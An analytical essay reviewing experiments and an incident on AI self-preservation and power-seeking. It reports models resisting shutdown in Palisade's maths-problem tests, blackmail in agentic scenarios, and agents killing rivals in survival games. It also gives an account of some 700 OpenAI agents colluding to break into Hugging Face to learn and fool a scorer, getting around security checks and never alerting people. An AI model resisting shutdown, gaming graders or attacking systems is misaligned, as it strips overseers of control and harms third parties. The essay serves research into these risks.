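Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, tested shutdown more directly. They gave 13 models a series of maths problems and, partway through, told each model that asking for the next problem would shut it down. They counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. Thorstad reports that OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

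Telling the models to allow the shutdown reduced resistance to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted 67% of the time when told to shut down even if this interfered with its task. The rate fell to 2% when it was told that shutdown took priority over every other instruction.

The original test orders a model to finish the problems and also to accept a shutdown that prevents it from finishing. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* tests whether this conflict explains the resistance. The team ran 1,000 episodes of each version with Gemini 2.5 Pro and applied a stricter standard than Palisade did. A model counted as complying only if its next action triggered the shutdown, so even saving its answers first was a failure.

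| What Gemini 2.5 Pro faced | Complied at once |
|---|---|
| A shutdown that would interrupt its task | 7% |
| The same, with an advance warning that it must comply | 84% |
| Clear instructions that shutdown takes priority | 100% |
| The same, and people will wipe it and replace it with a newer model | 100% |
| A shutdown after it has finished the task | 100% |

With the clear instructions, o3 and o4-mini also complied in all 500 runs of each version, whether or not the researchers mentioned replacement. These results are reassuring, but they don't rule out rare failures. A model that resisted in 0.3% of runs would have about a 5% chance (0.997¹⁰⁰⁰) of showing no resistance in 1,000 runs, yet it would resist about 3,000 times in a million uses.

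Google DeepMind concluded that conflicting instructions explain the original behaviour better than a survival drive does. In its setup, Palisade's clearer wording worked less well than Google DeepMind's own. It takes this as further evidence that small changes in phrasing have large effects. It also noted that in 33% of the episodes where Gemini didn't comply with the original shutdown message, the model's reasoning raised the possibility that getting around the message was the real puzzle. That figure rose to 89% in the episodes where Gemini didn't comply despite the advance warning.

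The disagreement here is smaller than it seems. Palisade never claimed that models value survival for its own sake, and one of its researchers attributes much of the resistance to something like a drive to complete tasks. The theory of shutdown incentives also predicts resistance for this reason. Resistance that is common during a task and absent afterwards fits that account well.

A commenter on Google DeepMind's post made a similar objection, arguing that models can recognize that avoiding shutdown is useful but for now give more weight to explicit instructions. If so, forbidding dangerous behaviours one by one might not work for long, because there will always be others that nobody thought to forbid. One of the researchers replied that a model may have a narrow tendency to avoid shutdown because it would interrupt the current task. Alternatively, training may have given it a general tendency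 to protect itself in many situations. He thinks instruction following and the narrow tendency are enough to explain the results. The commenter doubted that the distinction matters, since a more capable model would recognize that avoiding shutdown helps with more of its tasks.

The researcher is right about what the experiment shows. A model that shuts down whenever people clearly ask isn't an indifferent AI, because what people want changes what it does. But these experiments used a few maths problems, so they don't show whether training on longer and harder tasks will weaken that responsiveness. Thorstad adds that most of the 13 models gave little sign of resistance, and that none could have caused serious harm by continuing. Clark, whose argument gives reason to expect resistance, considers it an open question whether leading models represent shutdown as a loss at all.

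The prospect of replacement prompted blackmail in the blackmail experiments but made no difference in the shutdown experiments. The instructions may explain this, because people had plainly told the models in the shutdown tests to accept being shut down, while the executive in the blackmail scenario never asked for the model's cooperation.

### Agents that compete for the same resource

The evidence on resource rivalry is thinner than the evidence on human interference, such as replacement and shutdown, and comes mainly from games among AI agents. In *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024), Piatti and colleagues had five agents share a lake holding up to 100 tonnes of fish. The fish left each month doubled, up to the lake's limit, so the agents could take 50 tonnes a month, or 10 each, indefinitely. Most models soon emptied the lake. Averaged over this game and two similar ones, about a shared pasture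 and pollution, even the best model preserved the resource in fewer than 54% of runs. The researchers attributed most failures to poor reasoning about the long-term effects of a catch, so an AI can ruin a shared resource without gaining anything by it.

In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) put agents in a simulated world where they needed energy to stay alive. The agents could gather energy, share it, or kill other agents for it. They shared when energy was plentiful, but under extreme scarcity, agents based on the strongest models attacked more than 80% of the time.

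The violence increased as energy became more valuable, which is close to what a theory of resource rivalry would predict. But the simulation offered killing as one of a few ordinary moves, much as a board game does, and the victims were other agents, so the result doesn't show that a model would take electricity from a hospital.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, a large group of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking a computer-security exam called ExploitGym, which was not set up to test whether they would do this. Each agent had to use a particular flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of text, but in an estimated 30% to 40% of the programs, the text could not be retrieved using that flaw. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the models acted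 in ways that conflicted with the goals of their assigned tasks, and notes that they were operating under reduced safeguards.

Early accounts explained the break-in as a search for answers. Fortune (2026) wrote in July that the agents were searching Hugging Face's datasets for material that would let them pass. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days on OpenAI's premises and gave a different explanation in August, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt is Redwood Research's chief scientist.

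They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents could already produce the hidden text for their tasks, but they thought an automated scorer might read their records and fail them for getting it the wrong way. They attacked another company to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. In fact, OpenAI wasn't using a scorer that read the records.

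The investigators used an AI model to classify the reasons that 100 agents gave when they joined the attack. An agent could have several.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Exploring whatever was available | 44 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

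The scorer was the main reason for about 60 of the agents, and solutions or records were the main reason for about 30. The investigators didn't have time to check these classifications carefully.

Two-thirds of the agents sought infrastructure or login details, mainly to get a passing score. This is a real case of agents acquiring what other people controlled because it looked useful. But there was little rivalry over resources, since Hugging Face could still use its data after an agent had copied it, and nothing suggests that the agents were trying to keep the servers after their exam was over.

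The break-in is harder to describe as resistance to control. The agents often looked for ways around automated security checks that blocked their next step, but they rarely reasoned about hiding from people. When Hugging Face locked them out, some reported the problem to the other agents and waited.

Many agents also ran experiments that would probably ruin their own attempt, so that the group could learn more about the scorer. Some recruited volunteers who had little computing budget left and pressured those who hesitated. One agent with a very large remaining budget worried that it was giving up its chance of passing, but then decided that it had probably failed already. It reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Another agent abandoned a risky plan to tamper with the scorer because it thought the plan would help in fewer than 5% of cases and might ruin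 its attempt in more than 20%.

These agents were comparing what they stood to gain and lose, much as the inequality describes. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents that began looking for ways to cheat usually had impossible tasks. An agent with an impossible task gets nothing by following the rules, so almost any chance of success is worth taking. If developers gave agents credit for reporting that a task can't be done, agents would gain more by being honest.

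But self-interest doesn't explain everything the agents did. They shared discoveries that didn't improve their own scores, and they seldom left the work to others. This may be because about 95% of the agents in the attack were instances of a single internal model, and because OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in some situations. Their cooperation weakens the hope that many AIs would check one another, because it began within hours and without instructions from people.

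Agents often recognized that the attack was outside their task, and some asked whether it was ethical, but these concerns did little to stop them. Of the 533 agents active on the message board as the attack grew, more than 90% quickly joined. One explained, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." However, one agent refused to take part because the activity was malicious, and another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to data. The investigators found between three and six agents that considered alerting people, but none did.

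This behaviour suggests weaker scruples than the blackmail results do, because these agents understood the objection and acted anyway. It is also unlikely to have been isolated. CyberScoop reports that, according to OpenAI, the behaviour emerged in the company's research environment more than two months earlier and was as much a failure of alignment as of security. Wijk and colleagues didn't investigate how training produced it, or whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances.

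### What the critics object to

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares research on scheming AIs to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. Researchers were excited when a chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" at a swan. Later, the psychologist Herbert Terrace recorded everything his own chimpanzee, Nim, signed. He found that trainers had been prompting the answers without realizing it, and that much of the signing was just Nim repeating signs until food arrived.

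Summerfield and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, think studies of AI make similar mistakes. They object that many rely on striking anecdotes, lack proper control conditions, have no clear theory of what would count as scheming, and describe models as if they had human intentions. They want better evidence because they take the risk of scheming seriously.

They argue that the framing of the shutdown experiments makes an ordinary result sound sinister. If a model were told to recommend one dessert and also told that another is better, it might waver between the two, and nobody would call this a threat to humanity. A model that wavers between finishing its problems and shutting down may be doing the same thing. They object to the blackmail scenario because its designers closed off other ways of reaching the goal and put the model under strong pressure. A model that plays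 the role such a scenario sets up doesn't thereby show how it would act outside it.

The dessert comparison is persuasive about the original shutdown test, and Google DeepMind's later experiments largely support it. The objection about controls is weaker against *Agentic Misalignment*, which compared models with and without a threat. A Palisade researcher has also responded to the suspicion that experimenters search until they find something alarming. He says his team saw shutdown resistance in about the second thing it tried, though he agrees that showing a behaviour can happen doesn't explain when or why it does.

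If a model controls a real email account, a threat it sends while playing a role is still a threat, so the comparison to an actor matters less than it might seem to. Whether the model is acting does matter for predicting what it will do elsewhere, which is Summerfield and colleagues' point.

The Hugging Face incident avoids some of these problems. Nobody wrote a story to tempt the agents into attacking a company, and the company was real. But there was no control group, and much of the explanation depends on the agents' written reasoning, which may not reflect what caused their actions. The investigators also relied heavily on one of the models involved in the attack to read the transcripts, and they warn that it may have given too charitable a picture.

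### Stakes that no experiment has reached

None of these systems had a serious chance of gaining lasting power over people. Successful blackmail would have postponed a shutdown at a fictional company, and a model that resisted Palisade's script got to work on a few more maths problems. The agents at Hugging Face reached real servers, but most of those on the message board stopped running at the same moment early on July 12th, probably because something outside the group ended their runs. Hugging Face shut out the rest a day later.

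Researchers could learn more by measuring how often a model misbehaves when misbehaviour has a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of success, or when an honest alternative would achieve half of its goal. If the rate rose with the chance of success and fell as the alternative improved, that would be much stronger evidence that the model calculates what it would gain than any single rate could be.

Tests with small stakes can't show whether an AI would always refuse to disempower people or would do it for a large enough gain. Suppose one AI refuses whatever the gain, and another refuses unless the gain is worth more than 20 proofs. Both refuse in every test where misbehaving is worth 10 proofs, and they would behave differently only if it was worth more than 20.
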